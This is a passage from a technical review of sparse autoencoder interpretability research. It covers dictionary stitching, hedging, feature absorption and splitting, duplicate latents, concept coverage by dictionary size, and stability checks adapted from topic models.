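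Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cuts its error by almost 10 per cent. The full step from 768 to 1,536 latents cuts it by 18 per cent, so novel latents account for only a little over half of the gain. To get the rest, Leask and colleagues swap the reconstruction latents. They link every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold, then replace each linked group in the smaller dictionary with its counterpart from the larger one. Swaps usually lower L0, because the larger dictionary describes the same information with fewer active latents. Some latents in the larger dictionary link to several in the smaller one, so they may represent combinations.

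Bussmann and Leask also used stitching to build new dictionaries. They started with the 768 latents, added the novel ones from each larger dictionary in turn, and retrained the decoder. A stitched dictionary of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary one with 98,304. But stitching in only novel latents raises L0. A stitched dictionary with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Weakening the sparsity penalty of an ordinary SAE would also raise L0 and lower the error, so the comparison does not show that stitched dictionaries make better use of their latents.

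### Why one threshold does not fit every dictionary

For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4. The calculation above suggests a possible reason. It assumed a single neighbour, but several latents can cover a direction together, and a large dictionary has more of these partial neighbours. If two latents in the smaller dictionary are at right angles and each has a similarity of 0.6 to the inserted latent, together they capture 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 of its squared length. Adding the inserted latent would then raise the error, even though neither similarity reaches 0.7.

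An analyst who applies the 0.7 threshold to a new model could therefore mistake many latents that add nothing for novel ones. It is safer to insert a random sample of latents, measure the change in error, and set the threshold from the results. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) treats comparisons of single latents, groups and whole dictionaries as complementary, which fits cases where two neighbours cover a direction only together.

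### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

The best-known evidence on which concepts a small dictionary misses comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the smallest had nothing related near the same directions.

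Templeton and colleagues measured coverage by giving Claude a prompt that named a concept and taking the five most active latents on the last token. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation picked out the concept specifically. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60 per cent of them.

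They repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries, using their published shares of dead latents.

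| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | about 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to cover a concept found once in a billion tokens. They suggest a link with Zipf's law, by which the n-th most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary of N latents covers the N most common concepts, the rarest one it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N, which matches the observed pattern.

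An analyst can use this rule to choose a rough minimum dictionary size. Someone who needs latents for concepts that appear once in 100,000 tokens should plan for well over 100,000 live latents, because 100,000 gives only an even chance. The rule comes from one model and from concepts with one-word names, and the word counts include errors. For example, "lead" is both a metal and a verb. The SAEs also trained on text much like Claude's own training data, so a rare concept may lack a latent either because the SAE trained on too few examples of it or because Claude represents it weakly.

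A dictionary can represent a concept without having a latent specific to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Their coverage figures count only concepts with a specific latent. Having such a latent matters to someone who wants to find or edit a concept through a single latent, but much less to someone who only needs a good reconstruction.

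Coverage can level off if the list of concepts is short. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compared SAEs for image models with the concepts that a supervised model had learned from two image collections, and found that coverage stopped improving beyond a certain width. But coverage of any fixed list must eventually stop improving, and a list of common concepts will be fully covered long before the dictionary is large enough to include rare ones. A test list should include concepts at or below the lowest frequency the analyst cares about.

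### Missing concepts contaminate the latents that exist

A concept without its own latent can also distort other latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary is too small to give two correlated concepts a latent each, one latent takes on part of both.

Their simplest experiment has two concepts, A and B, with directions at right angles and a strength of 1 when present. The SAE has only one latent. A is present in 25 per cent of inputs, and B is present in a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally the latent would point along A alone, but after training its component along B was about a quarter as large as its component along A.

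The squared error explains why. If the latent points exactly along A, it misses B completely in the 5 per cent of inputs that contain both, for an average error of 0.05. If it leans towards B by an angle θ, and the encoder uses the same direction, the average error is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The first term is the error on inputs with only A, and the second is the error on inputs with both. The error is lowest at about 13 degrees, where it is 0.038. At that angle the component of B is 0.24 times that of A, close to the ratio the trained SAE learned. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because B never occurs without A, so the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one.

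Chanin and colleagues also varied how concepts A and B occurred together. When the two were independent, the single latent learned A cleanly, although the SAE's constant vector absorbed some of B. When B was more likely with A present but also occurred alone, the latent mixed in some of B under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When B was less likely with A present, the latent acquired a negative component of B at any penalty. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated concepts correctly.

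Hedging mixes concepts because the dictionary has too few latents. An L0 that is too low also mixes concepts, as the synthetic tests with five and fifty concepts showed. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They gave a copy of each SAE, without the added latents, the same extra training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a concept that a new latent took over, its decoder direction should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with the copy, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

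They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far worse in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at every size. In one case they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a stylesheet link. It had apparently been representing part of the stylesheet concept.

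Stitching leaves the old latents unchanged, so it cannot show how much purer they would be if the missing concept had its own latent during training. It may also understate the new latent's value, since the old ones already supply part of its contribution. Hedging could be one reason why swapping matched latents lowers the error after the novel ones are in place, although Leask and colleagues did not test this.

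Many researchers assume that every SAE for a language model is too small in this sense. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data with known concepts, recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents because that is fewer than the number of concepts in the data. In its tests, the SAEs that recovered the concepts best had poor explained variance, and those with the best explained variance recovered them poorly. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, how well it reconstructs its input is a poor measure of whether its latents match those concepts.

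### How training divides latents among concepts

If small dictionaries miss rare concepts and mix correlated ones, a larger dictionary should help, provided that training uses the extra latents for missing concepts. Michaud and colleagues examine when it would. They assume that each latent serves one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The expected loss is then a sum over concepts,

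Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is the frequency of concept i, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ is the loss on that concept when it is present. Training has to divide N latents so that this sum is as small as possible. Hedging and absorption both violate the assumptions, so the model is a simplification.

If a concept is either absent or present at full strength, its first latent lowers the loss when the concept is present from 1 to the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't lower it further. Averaged over all inputs, the first latent lowers the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the concept's frequency. This reduction is largest for the most common concepts, so the best dictionary covers those first, which is consistent with the results for Claude.

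Concepts that vary continuously can use up many more latents. Suppose a concept is a circle of directions, as the days of the week might be. Four latents, pointing along the positive and negative halves of two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. Most points need two of them, and the activations add up to 1.27 on average. With 8 evenly spaced latents the average is 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006. Tiling the circle with latents that each cover a small arc therefore lowers the L1 penalty, even though it adds no new concept to the dictionary.

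The model also explains the slow growth in concepts described with the scaling laws. There, the frequency pᵢ of the concept with rank i falls as 1/i^(1+a), and the loss on a concept with n latents falls as n^(−b). Giving concept i one more latent reduces the total loss by about pᵢbn^(−b−1). When the latents are divided in the best way, this reduction is the same for every concept, since otherwise moving a latent from one concept to another would lower the total loss. The number of latents per concept therefore falls with rank as 1/i^g, where g = (1 + a)/(1 + b).

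If b is larger than a, g is below 1 and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If b is smaller than a, the common concepts keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows. The rarest concept found has about one latent, so the number of concepts found grows only as N^(1/g), the same rate as the N^((1+b)/(1+a)) given earlier. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, ten times as many latents find about 5.4 times as many concepts, and the most common concept eventually receives about 30 per cent of the latents.

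A single manifold can take up an even larger share of the latents. In the simulation where 100 million latents found 3 million concepts, every other concept was either present or absent, so about 97 per cent of the latents went to the manifold.

### Whether real dictionaries tile

The model's prediction depends on a and b, which nobody knows for a real network. To estimate a, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other. They took a to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but the power in their formula is −(1 + a), so the value of a would be negative and the model would not apply to these dictionaries. Tiling itself may also make latent frequencies differ from concept frequencies.

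The results for Claude offer another check on the model, in which the frequency of the rarest concept found falls as N^−(1+a) without tiling and as N^−(1+b) with heavy tiling. Between Templeton and colleagues' smallest and largest dictionaries, the number of live latents grew about 11-fold and the cut-off frequency fell by about the same factor. With a = 0.5 and no tiling, it should have fallen nearly 40-fold. Either concept frequencies fall off more slowly than a = 0.5 implies, as they would under Zipf's law, or tiling was already taking up latents. Coverage data alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

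Experiments on artificial data give better evidence about b. When all the points of a manifold lay at the same distance from the origin, as on a hollow sphere, adding latents kept lowering the SAE's loss slowly, with b around 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the distance varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance more realistic, since concepts can be present more or less strongly, and call this result probably the strongest argument that real SAEs avoid the problem.

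They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. Latents packed along a low-dimensional manifold should have decoder directions almost parallel to their neighbours', but few of Gemma Scope's latents did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. This is good evidence against dense tiling of circles, but weaker evidence against tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, since an eight-dimensional space has room for thousands of directions that are not nearly parallel.

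A feature count that keeps growing with dictionary size may mean that the sparsity penalty is too weak. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks on a task with a limited number of meaningful features and analysed them with dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. At moderate penalties, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising because the SAE split the same features more and more finely.

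Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined continuous concepts such as colour, temperature, age and the year in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each concept, they added latents one by one and measured how much of its variation the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the concept's manifold occupies. Some of the latents for the year responded to its final digit and so activated once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

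Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, because many partly redundant latents represent what a few could. It makes the result of two latents per dimension on artificial data look optimistic, but it is not evidence of runaway tiling. They did not measure how the number of latents per manifold, or the number of concepts found, grows with width. Their synthetic tests also suggest that L0 is a cause. When each input contained four manifolds, SAEs represented them most compactly at an L0 near 4, and dilution appeared at higher values.

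Their results also show a limit of stitching. Latents that belonged to the same manifold often had dissimilar decoder directions, so cosine similarity failed to group them. Statistics on which latents activate together grouped them much better. For example, two latents whose decoder directions are a quarter-turn apart on a circle have a cosine similarity of zero. If a small dictionary has one of them and a larger dictionary adds the other, the new latent has no close match and lowers the error, so it passes both tests for novelty. But it only covers another part of a concept that the small dictionary already partly represents. The 657 novel latents in GPT-2 therefore add information, but they may represent fewer than 657 new concepts.

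## Finding concepts that were split, absorbed, combined or duplicated

The number of live latents is a poor estimate of the number of concepts, because a concept can be split across several latents and a single latent can represent more than one concept. Reconstruction error does little to reveal either problem. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well on common evaluations while splitting one concept into several latents. The table lists four kinds of mismatch between latents and concepts, which need separate checks because some are much more harmful than others.

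| Outcome | Example | Decoder directions | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "Base64 text" becomes letters, digits and encoded text | Similar to one another | On different inputs |
| Absorption | "Starts with S" is silent on "short" | The specific latent includes part of the general direction | The general latent is off where the specific one is on |
| Composition | "Blue square" replaces "blue" and "square" | Close to a sum of simpler directions | Only where both concepts are present |
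| Duplication | Two latents for baseball | Nearly identical | On the same inputs |

### Splitting

The best-known example of a split concept comes from Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work at Anthropic, which Leask and colleagues summarise. A small dictionary had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for passages that encode ordinary text.

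A small calculation shows how this split lowers the training loss. Suppose every base64 token has a shared component of strength 1 and a component of strength 0.5 specific to its kind, with all components orthogonal. The best single latent points along the average of the three kinds and leaves a squared error of about 0.17 on each token. Three latents, one per kind, remove this error with still only one active per token. They take up two more dictionary entries, but the loss has no term for dictionary size.

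To find splits, an analyst can check whether several latents in a large dictionary together activate on the same inputs as one latent in a smaller dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a test that needs only one dictionary, plus labelled examples of a known concept. The test uses sparse probing to train a classifier for the concept on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. If adding a latent sharply improves the classifier, that latent probably carries a separate part of the concept.

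Chanin and colleagues score the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Suppose half of all words beginning with L are capitalized, and the dictionary has one latent that perfectly detects the capitalized words and another that perfectly detects the rest. Either latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, while the two together score 1. They found a pair like this in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the score for L jumped when they added the second latent, but the score for N did not.

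Splitting does little harm if the analyst knows about it, since the parts are easy to identify and a separate latent for capitals may be useful. It causes trouble when an analyst mistakes one part for the whole concept. This mistake is easier to make with continuous concepts, which can spread over many more latents through tiling.

How often concepts split depends on the training method. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with an optimization that searches for the best code for each input. The paper compares dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents on two image models and two language models, raising L0 from about 32 to 128 along with the width. Among latents that reappeared across training runs, 45 to 55 per cent of those in the small dictionary had at least two close matches in the large one. The share was 12 to 37 per cent for ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty,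 and lower for TopK SAEs.

In one example, a latent for golden retrievers in the small dictionary corresponded to six latents in the large one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shape. These six often activated on the same images, so they describe parts of a dog more than kinds of retriever. This counts as splitting for someone studying retrievers as a category, but it helps someone looking for a fur detector. The ordinary SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes.

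### Absorption

Suppose a general concept is present in 10 per cent of inputs, and a specific concept is present in 2 per cent, always together with the general one. With a separate latent for each, the average L0 is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. If the specific latent's direction becomes the sum of both directions, and the general latent stays off whenever the specific one is on, the average L0 falls to 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The reconstruction is the same if the concepts' strengths are constant, but the general latent now misses a fifth of the inputs that contain its concept.

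Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy experiment with four concepts whose directions were at right angles. One concept was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only with the common one. The rarer concept's latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the common concept's latent stopped activating whenever the rarer concept was present. The other two latents were unaffected.

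To study a real language model, they prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word, a task with a known answer for every word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise each letter from the activation vector at the word. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They repeated this for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every layer. No SAE's letter latents matched the probes.

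One SAE had a latent for words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the probe could classify that word and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent for the word "short" activated. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong. It therefore contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent did on other words.

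To check whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. It fell much further than when they zeroed any other latent. They then removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test. The effect disappeared, so the model was relying on the S component.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption, but no choice of width or sparsity eliminated it. Width probably matters because a wide dictionary has room for many latents for single words, and each of these can absorb the feature for its word's first letter.

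Sparsity also changes the kind of error. At low L0 the letter latents had high precision but low recall, as absorption would produce, and at high L0 the reverse was true. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, so Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal. Probing with several latents on the same model worked best at a higher L0, about 200.

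Absorption is easy to miss because the texts that activate a latent most strongly all look right. The search has to start from labelled examples that should activate the latent but do not. For each one, the analyst finds the latents that are active instead and checks whether one of them contains the missing direction and affects the model's answer through it. Testing a latent's sensitivity on new texts that fit its apparent meaning can reveal the same gaps without a probe.

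Absorption doesn't harm reconstruction, but it does harm when someone uses a latent as a detector, for instance to monitor a model for deceptive behaviour. The detector may work in most cases but miss specific ones that have their own latents, and these failures can't be seen from its activations.

### Composition and meta-SAEs

In absorption, one concept always implies the other, but composition can happen even when the two concepts are independent. Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with images that each show one of three shapes in one of three colours. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape has six latents and needs two active per image, whereas a dictionary with a latent for each combination has nine and needs only one active.

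Four properties with ten values each need 40 latents if each value gets its own, but 10,000 if each combination does, so this kind of composition is mainly a problem in wide dictionaries. In practice, an SAE can combine just the common pairings and keep separate latents for the rest.

The nine-latent dictionary has no latent for "blue", so to detect or edit that concept, an analyst has to find the three blue latents and treat them as a group. If the training images included no blue triangles, a combined dictionary would also have no latent for one, while the six-latent dictionary could still represent it by activating "blue" and "triangle". However, the combined latent works better for someone who only wants to find blue squares.

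A combined latent's direction is similar to those of the concepts it combines, and to those of other combined latents that share one of them. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", and of 0.5 to "blue circle". Leask and colleagues look for such shared parts with the method that broke down the Albert Einstein latent. They train a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, and they call the directions it learns meta-latents.

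They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It used four meta-latents per direction on average and explained 55 per cent of the variance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5 per cent of a random vector in 768 dimensions. The dictionary's directions therefore share a lot of structure, although almost half of their variance remains unexplained.

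To test whether the decompositions made sense, they had GPT-4o-mini write explanations of the latents and the meta-latents. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick out that latent from five. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that the meta-latents carry recognisable meaning. It is weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the latent's true parts, because a few related topics can be enough to rule out four random alternatives.

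The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. Sums of latents from a small dictionary can therefore approximate many latents in the large one.

Absorption or splitting could also explain why a meta-SAE breaks a latent into parts. The latent for rugby, for example, broke down into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. The R component could be a sign of absorption, since a latent for "rugby" could take over representing the word's first letter. Split latents also share a direction, which a meta-SAE would find too. The meta-SAE detects shared components, but an analyst needs the activations to work out how they arose.

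### Duplicates and redundant topics

Two latents are duplicates if they have nearly the same direction and activate on the same inputs. Both conditions are necessary. In the base64 calculation, the three split latents had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one another but never activated together. Latents for "blue" and "square" would always activate together in a collection where all squares, and only squares, are blue, even though they represent different concepts.

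A practical test pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour by decoder direction and keeps the pairs with a similarity above, say, 0.9. The overlap of each pair is the number of inputs that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. If one latent is active on 1,000 inputs, the other on 900, and both on 850, the overlap is 850/1,050, or 81 per cent. Pairs with a high overlap are likely duplicates, and pairs with almost none are more likely to be a split concept.

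A final check is to merge the pair. If the second latent's activation is a and the similarity between the two directions is ρ, moving that activation to the first latent shifts the reconstruction by a squared distance of 2a²(1 − ρ). With a similarity of 0.98 and an activation of 1, the squared distance is only 0.04.

Filtering pairs by decoder direction first saves a lot of computation and probably misses few duplicates. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5. Those pairs came from different dictionaries, though. Latents in the same dictionary compete to describe an input, so they are more likely to have similar directions but activate separately.

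The most detailed counts by width come from Choi and colleagues, who trained six types of SAE as baselines for their own method. The table shows their counts of duplicated and dead latents at an L0 of about 32 for two small language models, averaged over three runs.

| Latents | GPT-2, L1 penalty | GPT-2, TopK | Pythia-160M, L1 penalty | Pythia-160M, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 161 duplicated, 6 dead | 27 duplicated, 0 dead | 247 duplicated, 1 dead | 15 duplicated, 0 dead |
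| 6,144 | 357 duplicated, 845 dead | 91 duplicated, 0 dead | 640 duplicated, 1 dead | 51 duplicated, 0 dead |
| 12,288 | 366 duplicated, 7,243 dead | 205 duplicated, 0 dead | 1,369 duplicated, 709 dead | 121 duplicated, 0 dead |

In three of the four columns, duplicates grew faster than the dictionary. In the widest L1 dictionary for GPT-2, most latents were dead, which left fewer to be duplicates. A higher L0 reduced both duplicates and dead latents. On Pythia, raising L0 from about 32 to 130 in the widest L1 dictionary reduced duplicates from 1,369 to 490 and dead latents to zero. Choi and colleagues count duplicates by direction alone, so the figures may include some split concepts.

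The L1 penalty may explain part of the difference between the two types of SAE. One latent with an activation of 2 has the same L1 penalty as two identical latents with activations of 1 each, so removing the copy would not lower the penalty. In a TopK SAE, the copy would take up one of the k places for active latents. But a limit on active latents does not always prevent duplicates, because copies can be active on different inputs. In SAEs based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, 4,809 of 12,288 latents on Pythia were duplicates.

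Choi and colleagues' method penalizes latents for having similar directions, but only when they are active on the same input. On the image model CLIP, a dictionary of 12,288 latents had 5,564 duplicates without this penalty and 1 duplicate with it.

Duplicate latents inflate any count of concepts and waste labelling effort. They also weaken experiments on single latents, because switching off one copy leaves the other active. They waste capacity but do not directly worsen reconstruction.

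Topic models can contain redundant topics too, and analysts look for them with a measure called exclusivity. *Exploring Topic-Metadata Relationships with the STM* (Schulze, Wiegrebe and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the degree to which the words that characterise a topic occur only in that topic. A simple version divides a word's probability in one topic by the sum of its probabilities in all topics. In the earlier example, "court" had a probability of 0.04 in the law topic and 0.01 in the sport topic, so its exclusivity to law is 0.8. If the model had two identical law topics, the exclusivity of "court" to each would fall to 0.04/0.09, or 0.44.

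Like decoder similarity, exclusivity cannot distinguish duplicates from splits, because topics for criminal law and contract law would also share "court". The analyst has to check whether the two topics appear in the same documents. High exclusivity is also weak evidence that a topic makes sense, since a topic made of rare, unrelated words can be highly exclusive. Schulze and colleagues therefore combined exclusivity with three other measures, including coherence and held-out likelihood, to choose K for a collection of tweets by German members of parliament. Both 15 and 20 topics looked good, and they chose 15 because fewer topics are easier to interpret.

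### Why sparsity favours splitting and absorption

The example with 10 and 2 per cent shows that absorption can lower L0. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader result for a general and a specific concept at right angles. In the proof, the specific latent takes over a share α of the general concept's strength on inputs where both concepts are present, while the reconstruction stays the same. The share α runs from 0, where the latents are separate, to 1, where absorption is complete.

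With both strengths equal to 1, the activations add up to 2 when α is 0. At α = 0.5, the general latent has an activation of 0.5 and the specific one √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12, for a total of 1.62. At α = 1, only the specific latent is active, with an activation of √2, or 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore falls as absorption increases. In a TopK SAE, absorption helps only at α = 1, when the general latent switches off and frees a place for another latent.

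The proof assumes equal reconstruction, but a single direction can achieve this only if the strengths of the general and specific concepts keep the same ratio. For example, if the general concept has strength 2 and the specific one has strength 1, a latent that points equally along both directions leaves a squared error of 0.5, and the general latent would have to activate weakly to correct it. Because strengths vary in real models, absorption is likely to be partial in many cases.

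Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion by asking which dictionaries could be optimal. A simplified version of the argument uses latents for "dog" and "labrador", with directions u and v at an angle θ and activations p and q. Tilt the labrador direction slightly towards the dog direction, from v to v + εu, and lower the dog activation from p to p − εq. The reconstruction does not change:

(p − εq)u + q(v + εu) = pu + qv.

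The dog activation falls by εq. The labrador activation rises by only about εq cos θ, which compensates for rescaling the tilted direction to length 1. The total activation falls unless the two directions are identical, so a dictionary with both latents cannot be optimal. The change is possible because every labrador is a dog, so the dog latent is active whenever the labrador latent is, and its activation can be reduced. If the labrador concept could occur without the dog concept, the tilted latent would wrongly add some of the dog direction in those cases.

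A dictionary can avoid this instability by splitting "dog" into a separate latent for each breed. It can also avoid it through absorption, where the dog latent is active only for breeds that have no latent of their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "any other dog". If a dictionary has no general dog latent, that is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

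Dorrell tested the condition on about 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 SAE. On the kind of text used for training, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French, German and program code, and they tended to involve one latent that was active only when another was. The result fits the theory, but it concerns relations among latents and cannot show which hierarchies the network itself represents. It also gives analysts a reason to repeat checks for nested latents on the kind of text where they plan to use the SAE.

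In both arguments, the problem comes from a loss that scores each input separately. Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch, and it applies mainly to latents with similar directions. For 100 inputs from the earlier example, with all strengths equal to 1, the penalty before any weighting for similarity is √10 + √2, or 4.58, with separate latents and √8 + √4, or 4.83, with complete absorption. The L1 penalty is instead lower with absorption, at 10.8 compared with 12 for separate latents.

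The new penalty does not completely prevent absorption. In this example it is lowest when the specific latent has taken over a third of the general concept's strength. The penalty starts to resist absorption at a point that depends on how common and strong the two concepts are. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs, and 88.1 per cent were past that point.

In SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced both splitting and absorption compared with a standard BatchTopK SAE, without making reconstruction worse. Nested dictionaries reduced them further but reconstructed less well. Changing the loss reduced splitting and absorption at the same width and L0, which is good evidence that the loss causes part of the problem.

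### When training reaches neither outcome

These theories describe what the loss favours, but training may not find the best solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic data with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. In many settings, some concepts occurred only with a parent concept. The study tested whether the SAEs would recover the true directions or merge the nested ones, as the theory of absorption predicts.

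None of the 200 SAEs trained under a fixed protocol recovered all 256 concepts or had a latent that met the definition of a merger. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimization method over a full grid of settings, gave the same result. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in the first 200 runs the latent closest to a typical concept had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of latents that were active was also 10 to 28 times the true share of concepts present. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase.

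Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of concepts with a close match from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. Splits appeared only with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs under the fixed protocol.

The result does not contradict Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, which had only four concepts in 50 dimensions and so no superposition. Plascencia's data were much more crowded, with up to eight concepts present at once on average. Plascencia used only one set of true directions, a basic type of SAE with no method for reviving dead latents, and strict thresholds for counting a match or a merger. The tests show that a trained SAE can fail in a way the theory does not cover, but they do not show how often this happens on real activations.

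The encoder may be part of the cause. Choi and colleagues tested TopK SAEs on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions, with L0 set to the correct value of 60. With 3,072 equally common concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but with 12,288 concepts the average fell to 0.18. Their own method, which optimizes the code for each input, still reached 0.98. So the data contained enough information to find the directions, but the TopK SAEs did not find them.

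But a better encoder may not prevent splitting or absorption. Dorrell's theory assumes the best possible code for every input, so the closer a method gets to that code, the closer it should come to the splitting the theory predicts. This could be one reason Choi and colleagues' dictionaries split more latents than ordinary SAEs as they grew. The concepts in their synthetic data occurred independently, so those tests cannot show whether the method would recover nested concepts or absorb them.

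## Checking whether latents return when training is repeated

If a latent reflects something real in a network's activations, it should reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random starting point. Analysts have long used a similar check to choose the number of topics or clusters, K. They refit the model many times at each K and prefer a value at which the same groups recur. The check is easy to adapt to SAEs, but it is more useful for judging individual latents than for choosing a dictionary size.

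### Refitting topic models on resampled documents

Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham set out the procedure for topic models in *How Many Topics?* (2014). For each number of topics K, they fit a reference model to all the documents. They then fit a model with K topics to each of 100 random samples containing 80 per cent of the documents. The score for K is the average agreement between the reference model and the 100 others.

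To measure agreement, they reduce each topic to a ranked list of its top words. They compare the first word of two lists, then the first two words, and so on. At each depth, they divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. They then average these fractions. The lists "sport, win, award" and "win, sport, money" score 0, 1 and 0.5 at the three depths, for an average of 0.5. Words near the top count more because they are included at more depths.

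They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of two models' topics with the highest total similarity. If three pairs score 0.50, 0.50 and 0.61, the models' agreement is the average, 0.54.

Greene and colleagues tested the procedure with non-negative matrix factorization, which, like an SAE, describes each document as a sum of learned directions with non-negative weights. They tried every K from 2 to 12 on eight collections with known categories.

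| Collection | Labelled categories | Where agreement was high |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 5 | 5 |
| BBC sport | 5 | 4, and less so 5 |
| Guardian, 2013 | 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Irish Times, 2013 | 7 | 2 and 7 |
| New York Times, 1999 | 4 | Low point at 4 |
| New York Times, 2003 | 7 | 2, 4 and 7 |
| Wikipedia, broad categories | 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Wikipedia, narrow categories | 10 | 5 and 10 |

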